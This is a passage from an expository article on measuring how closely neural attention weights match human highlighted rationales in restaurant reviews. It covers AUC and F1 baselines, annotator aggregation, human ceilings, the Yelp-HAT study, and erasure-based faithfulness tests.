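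Other measures may still return a number in these cases, but the number isn't useful. If the rationale is empty, token F1 is 0 for any selection the model makes. If it covers the whole text, F1 depends only on how many words the model selects. Kappa is 0 in both cases.

The simplest solution is to leave these reviews out and report how many there were. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of recognizing correctly performed exercises, could compute an AUC for only 51 of its 60 combinations of person and exercise, so it recomputed the pooled AUC on the same 51 to make the two kinds of average cover the same data. Assigning 0.5 to the missing cases would pull the mean toward chance.

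### How certain is the mean?

The mean AUC would differ for another sample of reviews, and researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate by how much. They draw N reviews at random with replacement from the N in the dataset, so some reviews appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the mean AUC of this sample and repeat the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting means form a 95 percent confidence interval.

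The draws should be of whole reviews rather than individual words, because the weights within a review depend on one another. Similarly, *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* uses 5,000 draws of people, keeping each person's exercises together.

For the scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.29, the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.95, so three reviews establish almost nothing. For three scores of 0.73 it has no width at all, which is absurd and shows that the bootstrap needs a reasonable number of reviews to draw from. With a few hundred, the interval is close to

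mean ± 1.96 · s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the AUCs. If s is 0.2, then 400 reviews give an interval of about ±0.02. To compare two models, it is better to use the same draws for both and look at the difference each time, because a difficult review is likely to lower both scores.

This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of reviews. Retraining the same network from a different random start would change its attention somewhat, and other annotators would highlight other words.

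### Combining several annotators

Many datasets have more than one rationale per review. Suppose a second annotator of the restaurant review highlights only "painfully" and "slow", and a third highlights the whole phrase "service was painfully slow". There are four common ways to combine the three rationales:

| Combined rationale | Words | AUC of the attention vector |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: all annotators | painfully, slow | 0.938 |
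| Majority: more than half | service, painfully, slow | 0.905 |
| Union: at least one annotator | service, was, painfully, slow | 0.792 |
| Mean: share of annotators | painfully 1, slow 1, service 0.67, was 0.33 | Needs a threshold |

Sen and colleagues call the intersection a consensus map and the union a super map. The other three rationales all come from thresholding the mean, each at a different value. AUC requires thresholding because it is computed against binary labels, but rank correlation and KL divergence can use the mean directly.

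The intersection keeps the words that are hardest to dispute, but it shrinks as annotators are added, and one careless annotator can empty it. Reviews with an empty intersection have no AUC and are left out of the average. People tend to disagree most on these reviews, so a score against the intersection can look good partly because the hard cases are missing. The union can fill with words like "was" if one annotator highlights whole sentences. In the 50-word reviews of Sen and colleagues, where individuals highlighted 10 to 12 words on average, the consensus maps (intersection) had 5 words and the super maps (union) had 22.

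A majority rule is less sensitive to one unusual annotator. Brandl and Eberle averaged the rationales of the annotators who had chosen the correct label, about eight per sentence in one of their sentiment datasets, and applied a threshold of 0.5. With two annotators, however, a majority rule gives either the union or the intersection of their selections, depending on how it treats ties. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a word if at least half of the annotators selected it, which gives the union, whereas requiring more than half would give the intersection.

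A majority vote can also remove a coherent minority reading. In a hate speech example from *Disagreeing Rationales*, one of three annotators labeled a post offensive, while the other two labeled it hate speech. Only that annotator highlighted "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so a majority vote would discard all three words, whereas the mean keeps them at a third of full weight.

Researchers can also score the attention vector against each annotator separately and average the scores. In the example this gives (0.905 + 0.938 + 0.792) / 3 = 0.878, which differs from every score against a combined rationale. The average measures how closely attention matches a typical annotator, while a score against a combined rationale measures how closely it matches a composite that may not correspond to any annotator. Attention mass is the same either way, because the mass on the mean rationale always equals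 the average of the separate masses. AUC doesn't have this property, so researchers who report it for several annotators need to state which of the two they computed.

### What random attention would score

Random attention has an expected AUC of 0.5 on every review, so a behavioral similarity of 0.73 is a little under halfway from chance to a perfect score.

Token F1 has no fixed baseline. If the annotator highlights a share p of the words and the model selects the same number at random, precision and recall both average p, and so does F1. For the restaurant review this is 0.30, and with 90 more unhighlighted words it would be 0.03. Selecting every word does better than guessing. Recall is then 1 and precision is p, so

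F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

or 0.46 for the restaurant review.

A published score can look different when compared with a random baseline. Jakobsen and colleagues report an average token F1 of 0.29 for 16 transformers on two sentiment datasets and one of commonsense questions. Their method traces a prediction back through the network instead of using attention. Annotators highlighted about 30 to 33 percent of the words in these datasets, so randomly selecting the same share of words would probably have given about the same score.

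Sen and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared the kinds of words that people and models select. On 50-word reviews, the mix of word types in a random selection already had a correlation of 0.85 with the human mix. They therefore rescaled each model's correlation:

adjusted score = (model − random) / (1 − random)

This puts random selection at 0 and a perfect match at 1. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in the same way.

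### The human ceiling

Researchers usually use the agreement between two people as the benchmark for a high score. To calculate it with AUC, they treat one annotator's rationale as the truth and the other's as if it were an attention vector. Both rationales contain only ones and zeros, which simplifies the formula.

Let t be the true positive rate, the share of highlighted words that the second annotator also highlighted. Let u be the true negative rate, the share of unhighlighted words that the second annotator also left unmarked. Now draw one highlighted and one unhighlighted word at random:

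- The second annotator ranks the pair correctly by marking the first word and not the second, which has probability t · u.
- The pair is tied if the second annotator marked both words or neither, which has probability t · (1 − u) + (1 − t) · u.

Since ties count half,

AUC = t · u + ½ · [t · (1 − u) + (1 − t) · u] = (t + u) / 2

The products cancel, and the AUC is just the average of the two rates.

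If the first annotator's highlights in the restaurant review are treated as the truth, the AUC is (2/3 + 1) / 2 = 0.833, because the second annotator highlighted two of the first's three words and none of the other seven. If the second annotator's highlights are the truth, the AUC is (1 + 7/8) / 2 = 0.938, because the first highlighted both of the second's words and one of the other eight. The two ceilings for a pair of annotators are equal only if both highlight the same number of words, or by coincidence, so it is best to report their average. Sen and colleagues give a single number for each pair.

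The model scored 0.905 against the first annotator, while the second annotator scored 0.833. But the model ranked "great" second, a word neither person highlighted, so it is unlikely to reflect the first annotator's judgment better than the second annotator does. The model scored higher because its weights are graded. The second annotator did not mark "service", so it ties with all seven unhighlighted words and gets 3.5 points out of 7. The model ranked "service" fourth, above six of the seven, so it gets 6. As *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains, counting ties as half amounts to breaking them at random. The calculation treats the second annotator as having no opinion about the order of the unmarked words, although the interface offered no way to express one.

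### Making the comparison fair

One remedy is to have the model select as many words as the annotator it replaces. When the first annotator's highlights are the ground truth, the model replaces the second annotator and selects two words, "slow" and "great". It finds one of the three highlighted words and wrongly selects one of the seven others, so its AUC is (1/3 + 6/7) / 2 = 0.595. When the second annotator's highlights are the ground truth, the model selects three words, adding "painfully".

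| Whose rationale is the truth | Other annotator | Full attention weights | Attention cut to the same number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.833 | 0.905 | 0.595 |
| Second annotator | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Average | 0.885 | 0.921 | 0.766 |

On average, the full attention weights score above the human ceiling, and the cut weights score well below it. Sen and colleagues compared full weights with a ceiling built from yes-or-no highlights, which raised the attention scores relative to the ceiling. The gap they found between people and models would probably have been wider if they had cut the weights.

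Cutting discards information, such as the fact that "service" came fourth. The alternative is to give the human side graded values too. Averaging the second and third annotators gives "painfully" and "slow" a value of 1 and "service" and "was" a value of 0.5. Against the first annotator, this average scores 0.976, compared with 0.833 and 0.929 for the two annotators separately, and the model's 0.905 no longer looks exceptional. However, this method requires at least three annotators per review.

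Even in a fair comparison, agreement between people is not a strict upper limit on a model's agreement with them. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labeled items by the same rule but with random variation. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 with the annotators, who had 0.58 with each other. The model had learned the general tendency and applied it consistently, so only one side of the comparison was noisy. In further simulations, the model's advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared when it lacked information that the annotators used. The study simulated labels, not highlights, but people also highlight somewhat inconsistently, so a model that favors the words most people would mark could agree with each of them better than they agree with one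 another.

For the same reason, a score against a combined rationale is not comparable with a ceiling computed from pairs of individuals. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example from another task, in which four people and an automatic judge rated images. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, close to the average of 0.531 between two people. Its kappa with the majority of the four was 0.729, higher than that of any human pair. The judge was the same in both comparisons, but the majority is a less noisy target than one person. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), on the quality of scientific figures, also warns against reading a model's closeness to the average rating as better-than-human performance.

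The ceiling for a combined rationale should therefore also come from comparing individuals with a combined rationale. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this by repeatedly sampling single human responses and comparing them with the aggregate of all responses. But if the aggregate includes the person being tested, the ceiling will be too high. In the restaurant review, the first annotator's rationale is identical to the majority rationale, so that annotator would get a perfect score of 1, partly by agreeing with their own highlights. It is safer to compare each annotator with a combination of the others, and to score the model against those same combinations.

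## The case that attention resembles human judgement

Whether resemblance to human highlighting makes attention a good explanation depends on what people want explanations for. Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that people without technical training rarely want to inspect a system's inner workings. When the system seems to have failed, they want a remedy, such as a correction or compensation, and enough information to pursue one. An accurate account of the computation may be useless for this. Riedl gives the example of a system that justifies an action by reporting that, over many trials, this action was the most likely to maximize future reward.

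Riedl suggests modelling machine explanations on how people explain their own decisions. People don't know which neural activity led to a decision, so they give a plausible justification afterwards, and listeners accept it although they know it is not an exact record. A machine could give the explanation a person would give in the same situation. In an experiment Riedl cites, such explanations made non-experts trust autonomous systems more and feel more comfortable operating them.

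Sen and colleagues object that earlier tests of attention as an explanation manipulated the weights without involving people. Suppose a restaurant owner asks why a website's classifier labelled a review negative. If the site highlights "painfully slow", the owner can check those words and dispute them, much as they could with a person's answer. Attention also has an advantage over a separate program trained to write convincing explanations, because the weights are part of the computation that produces the label. Standard training never shows the network which words people highlighted, so any match with their choices reflects what it learned from the labels alone.

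The same facts about people can support the opposite conclusion. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about explanations written by language models, accepts that explanations have a social role. But it adds that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that they give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. If people's reasons can be this detached from their decisions, so can the reasons of a model that reproduces them. The argument from human justification can therefore show at most that attention is useful to the person reading it, and only if attention resembles human justification, which Sen and colleagues set out to test.

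### Collecting the highlights

Sen and colleagues' dataset, Yelp-HAT (short for "human attention"), contains Yelp restaurant reviews in which annotators marked individual words, whereas Pappas and Popescu-Belis had asked judges to rate whole sentences. Sen and colleagues recruited the annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Because these workers' income depends on how many tasks they finish, the researchers worried that they would mark only the most obvious words, or mark words at random.

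A preliminary study used 50 reviews of exactly 50 words and 50 of exactly 100 words, with two annotators per review. Annotators spent an average of 44 seconds and highlighted 9 words on the shorter reviews, compared with 70 seconds and 13 words on the longer ones. Sen and colleagues took this as a sign that the annotators were making informed choices. This is fairly weak evidence, since someone who carelessly marked every fifth word would also take longer and mark more words in a longer review. The overlap between annotators in the main study was well above chance, which is more convincing evidence.

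A pilot study with eight participants compared two procedures. In one, participants read the review, decided on the sentiment, and then reread it to highlight words. In the other, they could highlight while reading. The participants split evenly over which they preferred. Agreement, measured as the percentage of participants who selected the same phrase, was 73 percent when they read first and 69 percent when they highlighted freely. Reading first also brought the highlights slightly closer to the researchers' reference answers. Sen and colleagues therefore chose this procedure for the main study.

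With eight participants, a difference of four percentage points could easily be luck, but the order of labelling and highlighting still affects what the data mean. Annotators who have already chosen a label look back for words that support it. Their highlights are therefore justifications after the fact, as Riedl argues, rather than a record of which words swayed them during the first reading. Such highlights can support the claim that attention resembles human justification, but they are weak evidence that people and networks use the same words to decide.

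In the main study, three annotators read each of 5,000 reviews, producing 15,000 human rationales. According to Worcester Polytechnic Institute's project page, *YELP-HAT Dataset*, the annotators labeled each review as positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment they had chosen.

### The three models

Sen and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the reviews' star ratings, separately for reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words. They used 80 percent of each set for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. Two were small recurrent networks with additive attention and 100 hidden dimensions. One processed the review only forward, and the other processed it in both directions.

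The remaining model selects words outright instead of weighting them. One part, the generator, picks a subset of the words, and another part, the encoder, classifies the review from that subset alone. Both parts learn together by minimizing a cost of roughly this form:

cost = classification error + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (distance between selected words)

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favors unbroken phrases. The model is more accurate when it selects more words, so raising λ₁ shortens the selection but lowers accuracy. Sen and colleagues tuned λ₁ until the model selected about as many words as a person did, and they found the results extremely sensitive to both λ₁ and λ₂.

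On 50-word reviews, people chose the correct label 96 percent of the time, the bidirectional network 93 percent, the one-directional network 91 percent and the word-selection model 90 percent. On 200-word reviews, people were right 94 percent of the time, while both recurrent networks fell to 88 percent and the word-selection model to 77 percent.

### How much the selections overlap

The table shows behavioral similarity with individual annotators, with the consensus map (words that all three annotators highlighted), and with the super map (words that at least one annotator highlighted). The score expected by chance is 0.5.

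| Review length | Compared with | Another person | Bidirectional network | One-directional network | Word-selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | Individuals | 0.73–0.75 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.62–0.63 |
| | Consensus map | | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | Super map | | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 100 words | Individuals | 0.71–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.55 |
| | Consensus map | | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
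| | Super map | | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 200 words | Individuals | 0.69–0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.51–0.52 |
| | Consensus map | | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| | Super map | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The best evidence that attention resembles human judgement is the bidirectional network's score on 50-word reviews, which is about four fifths of the way from chance to the level of agreement between two people. The score is about two thirds of the way on 100-word reviews and a little over half on 200-word reviews.

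It helps to translate the human scores into words. In the 50-word reviews, the first annotator highlighted 10 words on average and the second 12, and the AUC between them was 0.73. If they had x words in common, the formula for comparing two yes-or-no selections gives

0.73 = ½ · [x/10 + 1 − (12 − x)/40]

and x is about 6. Two people choosing the same numbers of words at random would share 2.4. Six shared words correspond to a token F1 of about 0.55 and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42.

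The sizes of the combined maps give nearly the same answer. The three annotators highlighted 10, 12 and 12 words, a total of 34. The super map has 22 words and the consensus map has 5, so the overlaps between the three pairs of annotators must total 34 + 5 − 22 = 17 words, just under six per pair. Two annotators of the same short review therefore disagree about half of the words each highlights. The bidirectional network's agreement with the annotators approaches this level.

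Sen and colleagues emphasise that the network's score rises to 0.79 against the consensus map and falls to 0.64 against the super map. They infer that the network reliably gives high weights to the words everyone considers important, but less reliably to more subjective choices. This seems right, but 0.79 is not comparable with the 0.73 to 0.75 between individuals, because each annotator's highlights include the whole consensus map by definition. For example, an annotator who highlights 10 words in a 50-word text catches all 5 consensus words and only 5 of the other 45, for an AUC of about 0.94. The same annotator would score about 0.73 against the super map. Part of the annotator's advantage comes from being compared with their own highlights, but the network still scores well below both figures.

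### Why the one-directional network scores so low

Sen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two recurrent networks to context, because a bidirectional network has information from both sides of each word, as a person does. The gap may also arise because a one-directional network carries information from earlier words forward, so a high weight on a neutral word near the end may reflect "delicious" several words earlier. In that case, the low score reflects where the network stores information, and the network may rely on much the same words as people do.

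Under either explanation, a network can classify accurately without human-like attention. On 50-word reviews, the one-directional network trails by more than 0.1 in AUC but by only two percentage points in accuracy. On 200-word reviews, the two networks are equally accurate, and their AUCs against individuals differ by about 0.01, which is within the variation Sen and colleagues report.

They attribute the decline with length to the difficulty of long reviews, which have a less obvious prevailing opinion and are more likely to contain conflicting facts and opinions. Mixed opinions do confuse people. One review called the appetizers "meh" but recommended the restaurant for a quick meal, and its three annotators chose three different labels. The annotator who chose positive highlighted "go for it", and the one who chose negative highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere". But as reviews grow from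 50 to 200 words, the average AUC between people falls only from 0.74 to 0.70, while the bidirectional network's AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Difficulty that affects both people and networks can therefore explain only part of the network's decline.

### Do they choose the same kinds of words?

Sen and colleagues also compared the parts of speech that people and models favor, which they call lexical similarity:

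lexical similarity = corr(dist(words people selected), dist(words the model selected))

Here dist gives the share of selected words that fall into each of 36 categories, such as adjectives or personal pronouns, across all the reviews combined. corr is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of shares. For models that weight every word, Sen and colleagues select the highest-weighted words, as many as the person highlighted.

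Random selections already score 0.85 on 50-word reviews, because nouns are common in almost any selection and some categories hardly ever occur. After the adjustment that sets this baseline to 0, the bidirectional network's raw score of 0.99 becomes

(0.99 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.93

or 0.91 in the published results, presumably because those use unrounded figures.

| Adjusted lexical similarity | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
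|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional network | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| One-directional network | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Word-selection model | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

On short reviews, the human consensus maps and the bidirectional network's selections contain very similar proportions of the most common parts of speech. Adjectives make up 24 percent of the words in the human maps and 23 percent of the network's selections, and singular nouns make up 38 and 37 percent respectively. The main differences are in smaller categories. Past-tense verbs make up less than 1 percent of the human selections but 6 percent of the network's. Adverbs, a category that usually includes "not", make up 13 percent of the human selections and 9 percent of the network's.

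Sen and colleagues also compare these shares with the whole dataset, where they put adjectives at 2 percent and nouns at 9 percent. Those figures would mean people favor adjectives about twelvefold and nouns about fourfold. However, the published dataset shares add up to only about 32 percent, while the shares for people and the network add up to 100. If the dataset shares are scaled up to total 100 percent, adjectives make up about 6 percent of the text and nouns about 30 percent, so people favor adjectives about fourfold and nouns only slightly.

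A model can also easily achieve high lexical similarity with the wrong words. In "The food was great but the service was painfully slow", the annotator highlighted "service", "painfully" and "slow", which are a noun, an adverb and an adjective. A model that selected "food", "painfully" and "great" would match these categories perfectly, even though "food" and "great" refer to what the writer liked. High lexical similarity is therefore useful evidence only when the AUC is also high.

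### Positive words in negative reviews

The cross-sentiment selection rate addresses this weakness. It measures how often people or models select words whose usual sentiment is the opposite of the review's. Sen and colleagues take the usual sentiment from published lists of positive and negative English words. For negative reviews, the rate is

CSSRₙ = (positive words selected) / (negative words selected)

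and for positive reviews it is the reverse:

CSSRₚ = (negative words selected) / (positive words selected)

One of the sample reviews on the dataset's page begins "Food is good, but service terrible", later repeats that the food is good, and ends with the complaint that the service "kinda ruined my meal". If all of these words are on the lists, an annotator who highlighted both instances of "good" along with "terrible" and "ruined" would have a rate of 2/2, or 1, while one who highlighted only "terrible" and "ruined" would have a rate of 0.

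| 50-word reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Bidirectional network | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| One-directional network | 0.06 | 2.28 |
| Word-selection model | 0.08 | 0.44 |

In negative reviews, people highlighted about one positive word for every five negative ones. The paper describes this as selecting more positive words than negative ones, but by its formula that would require a ratio of positive to negative words above 1. The bidirectional network's ratio was almost the same as the human ratio. The one-directional network selected more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, so about 70 percent of the sentiment words it selected there were positive.

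This is probably the most striking difference between the two recurrent networks, given that the one-directional network still labels 91 percent of the short reviews correctly. If a website displayed this network's attention weights as an explanation, users would often see words of praise highlighted as the reason for a negative label. The bidirectional network would avoid this problem. This supports comparing attention with human highlights, since accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

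The rate is based on word lists that ignore context. If an annotator highlights "not good" in a negative review, "good" counts as a positive word although the phrase is negative. Some of the human rate of 0.20 may therefore come from negated praise. A matching rate also does not show that the network handles negation as people do, because the rate would be the same if the network selected "good" for some other reason.

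### Human-like but not faithful

Sen and colleagues claim that the attention of bidirectional networks can serve as a human-like explanation, and that the resemblance weakens as texts get longer. They do not claim that their results show how the networks decide. They regard attention as partly transparent, because it gives an easily understood weighting of the hidden states. But they accept that it is not faithful, as experiments from 2019 concluded after finding that very different weights could produce the same prediction. They call their findings initial answers and invite studies of other tasks.

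This position is consistent and avoids the most common objection to attention, but it is harder to reconcile with Riedl's reason for wanting explanations. People who seek a remedy need to know what caused a failure, such as a faulty sensor, an incomplete model or biased data. They cannot learn this from a justification that merely sounds human. If a classifier labels a glowing review negative because it has learned to associate the restaurant's name with complaints, highlighting the review's one mild criticism would look reasonable but lead the owner to try to fix the wrong problem.

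Riedl recognizes part of this difficulty. Riedl asks how incorrect explanations affect people's trust, and expects human-like justifications to be only one of several techniques because they cannot provide more detail when a user wants it. The argument is therefore much stronger for users who want to check whether a label is sensible than for those who need to find out why a label is wrong.

### How secure is the resemblance?

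The fair comparison in the AUC table is between people and the word-selection model, because both make yes-or-no selections. Ties lower the scores of such selections relative to full attention weights. On 50-word reviews, an AUC of 0.62 means that the word-selection model shares about four words with an annotator who highlighted ten, compared with six for another person and about two for random choice.

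Sen and colleagues add that the word-selection model is at a disadvantage because it favors consecutive words. If they had limited the attention weights to as many words as people selected, the bidirectional network's lead over this model might have shrunk or disappeared. Its lead over the one-directional network is more reliable because both networks have graded weights.

Matching the highlights in these reviews may also take little judgment. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained bidirectional networks on 2,436 of the Yelp-HAT reviews and held out another 1,046 for validation. They also built a simple map without a neural network. It keeps mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, and weights each word by how often annotators highlighted it in the dataset. On the 50-word reviews, this map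 reached an average precision of about 0.65. Random weights would score a little over 0.2 if annotators highlight about a fifth of the words.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the network's attention to imitate the simple map. This raised its agreement with people to about the map's level, a larger improvement than training it directly on the human highlights produced. The map's word weights come from the annotators' highlights, so it is not independent of them. But it gives "good" the same weight relative to "terrible" in every review, whether positive or negative. If a fixed list of words can match people better than a trained network's attention does, resemblance in short restaurant reviews is weak evidence of anything like human judgment. The cross-sentiment rate is harder to explain this way, because a list that ignores context would also tend to pick out praise in negative reviews.

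The same experiments suggest that the result depends on using simple networks. Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with one, three and five bidirectional layers and found that attention resembled human highlights less as they added layers, whichever training method they used. They attribute this to each layer mixing in more of the context, until the hidden states at different words are too similar for attention to distinguish. Classification improved as attention became less human-like.

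They also cite studies that found the attention of recurrent networks hardly plausible because it spreads over too many words. This doesn't contradict the scores in Yelp-HAT, because AUC ignores how evenly the weights are spread. A network could rank the words fairly well even if its attention faintly highlighted nearly every word in a review.

BERT, a widely used transformer, has the opposite tendency on the same dataset. Chriqui, Yahav and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning Human and Machine Attention for Enhanced Supervised Learning* that people highlighted about 21 percent of the words, while BERT gave only about 5 percent of them significantly more attention than average. These figures come from different criteria, so their ratio means little, and the positions of the words are more informative. BERT's attention was highest at the beginning of a review and then declined, whereas people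 spread their highlights more evenly, with some preference for the beginning.

### Evidence from eye movements

Some support for the resemblance comes from eye-tracking data, which Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) compared with additive attention in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* They used it instead of the yes-or-no highlights in Yelp-HAT, which they criticize for not showing which of two highlighted words matters more. One of their datasets has 400 sentences from film reviews, read by 12 people, and the other has 392 sentences from sources including Amazon and Twitter, read by 7 people.

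Eye tracking gives every word a graded value. In "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", readers spent 33 percent of their total reading time on "mesmerizing", 23 percent on "achieves" and 7 percent on "film". The network also focused on "mesmerizing". Across the datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that attention favored adjectives, adverbs and sentiment words, much as it did in Yelp-HAT. They concluded that attention, like human readers, focuses on important words, but that it also focuses on some wrong ones, which they attributed to insufficient learning.

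Eye-tracking avoids the problem that highlights are after-the-fact justifications, but it measures reading in general as well as the decision about sentiment. People look longer at long and unusual words, such as "mesmerizing", whatever the task. In the film review dataset, participants read normally and had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences. The agreement about kinds of words is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that networks classify sentiment the way people do.

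### Making attention more human-like

Researchers who want human-like explanations can guide a model's attention towards the words people highlight. *Attention-based Deep Learning Models for Text Classification and their Interpretability* (2020), the dissertation behind the Yelp-HAT study, also uses human highlights to guide a network's attention, with the aim of improving both its classifications and its explanations.

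Chriqui and colleagues later tested this idea with BERT. Their most successful method adds a term to the training objective that draws the attention in BERT's last layer toward the annotators' combined highlights. This helped most when training data were scarce and one label was rare. With 250 training reviews, only 1 percent of them with the rarer label, the classifier's AUC (its chance of ranking a random positive review above a random negative one) rose from 0.64 to 0.84. With 250 reviews split evenly between the labels, it was 0.98 with or without the highlights. Human highlights can help a model learn which words to use when it has seen few examples, but with enough examples BERT classifies these reviews just as well without attending to the same words as people do.

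## The case that resemblance is not faithful reasoning

If BERT can classify reviews just as well without human-like attention, the resemblance between attention and human rationales may reveal little about how a model chooses its labels. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure plausibility and faithfulness separately and keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful.

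This rule also excludes the correct labels, because a test based on them favors explanations of what the model should have done. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests of how well people perform with the help of an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would tend to trust the model's label when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

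An attention weight can be part of a model's computation and still make no difference to the result. Defenders of attention can point out that its weights, unlike these highlights, are part of the computation, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat this defense as a claim that needs testing like any other.

### Two classifiers with misleading agreement scores

Take the review "The food was great but the service was painfully slow", in which the annotator highlighted "service", "painfully" and "slow". Suppose a classifier labels every review that contains "but" as negative. Each of its hidden states consists of two numbers:

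hᵢ = (g, eᵢ)

The first number, g, is −1 at every word if the review contains "but" and +1 at every word if it doesn't. A bidirectional network can come close to this by passing the signal from "but" to both earlier and later words. The second number, eᵢ, measures how typical word i is of complaints. The attention scores depend only on eᵢ and give "slow" a weight of 0.80, "painfully" 0.08, "service" 0.05 and the other seven words 0.01 each.

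The final layer uses only the first number of the context vector. Because the weights add up to one,

c₁ = α₁g + … + αₙg = g

p(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(3c₁)) = 0.95

The AUC between attention and the human rationale is a perfect 1, but the attention weights have no effect on the label. Replacing "slow" with "quick" would leave the model's confidence at 0.95, while replacing "but" with "and" would reduce it to 0.05. Further training would not correct the attention weights, since changing them could not improve the prediction.

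Now suppose that the unhappy customers in another training set mostly wrote in the past tense and the happy ones in the present. A second classifier has learned to rely on "was". It has no recurrent network, so each hidden state depends on a single word: −1 for "was" and 0 for anything else. Each "was" in the review gets a weight of 0.45, and the other eight words get 0.0125 each. The context vector is then −0.9, and

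p(negative) = 1 / (1 + exp(4c)) = 0.97

Here attention correctly identifies the words that produced the label, but no sensible annotator would highlight them, so the AUC is 0.357, well below chance. Sen and colleagues found that their bidirectional network selected past-tense verbs far more often than people did, which suggests that this example isn't entirely unrealistic.

High agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Something like the "but" classifier also occurs in practice, at least with images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on randomly assigned labels. Although the network could do no better than chance, several popular explanation methods, based on gradients rather than attention, still produced sensible-looking maps of the important pixels.

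### Testing explanations by erasing words

DeYoung and colleagues turned the idea of erasing important words into two measures that have become standard. Let p(x) be the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full review x, r the selected words, and x∖r the review without them. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that produced a label ought to reduce the model's confidence in it. Sufficiency should be low, because those words ought to be enough to produce the label on their own. Neither measure requires a human rationale or a correct label. With the three highest-weighted words as the selection, they give the right verdict on both constructed classifiers:

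| | AUC with the human rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies on "but" | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Classifier that relies on "was" | 0.357 | 0.47 | −0.01 |

The slightly negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident when it has only the selected words.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over selections of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They tested a network that placed a recurrent layer and additive attention on top of BERT, and compared attention with two other ways of scoring its words. One was gradients. The other was LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model that estimates each word's effect. The results on film reviews were:

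| Source of the word scores | Average precision against human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, but deleting its top words reduced the model's confidence less than deleting LIME's did. LIME barely beat random scores on agreement but had the best results on both tests of faithfulness. Part of its lead may come from estimating the effect of altering words, which gives it an advantage on a test that deletes them. Attention's comprehensiveness was still more than twice that of random scores, and its sufficiency almost matched LIME's.

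### What erasure tests can get wrong

The best-known weakness of these tests is that deleting words leaves unnatural text, which a model is also unlikely to encounter in use, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) notes. Without the annotator's three words, the restaurant review becomes "The food was great but the was". If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

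*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a gentler kind of erasure, which sets a random part of each word's vector to zero. The size of that part depends on the word's importance score. The most important words lose the most when measuring comprehensiveness and keep the most when measuring sufficiency. This method uses every score and leaves all the words in place. But a partly erased vector is also not natural input, so the method probably reduces the problem rather than solving it.

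Repetition causes another difficulty. Suppose a model reads "Awful food, awful service, overpriced" and computes its confidence in a negative label as 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is 3 if "awful" appears at least once, plus 1 if "overpriced" appears. Its confidence in the full review is 0.98. One explanation selects the first "awful" and another selects "overpriced":

| Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is better) |
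|---|---|---|
| First "awful" | 0 | 0.03 |
| "Overpriced" | 0.03 | 0.25 |

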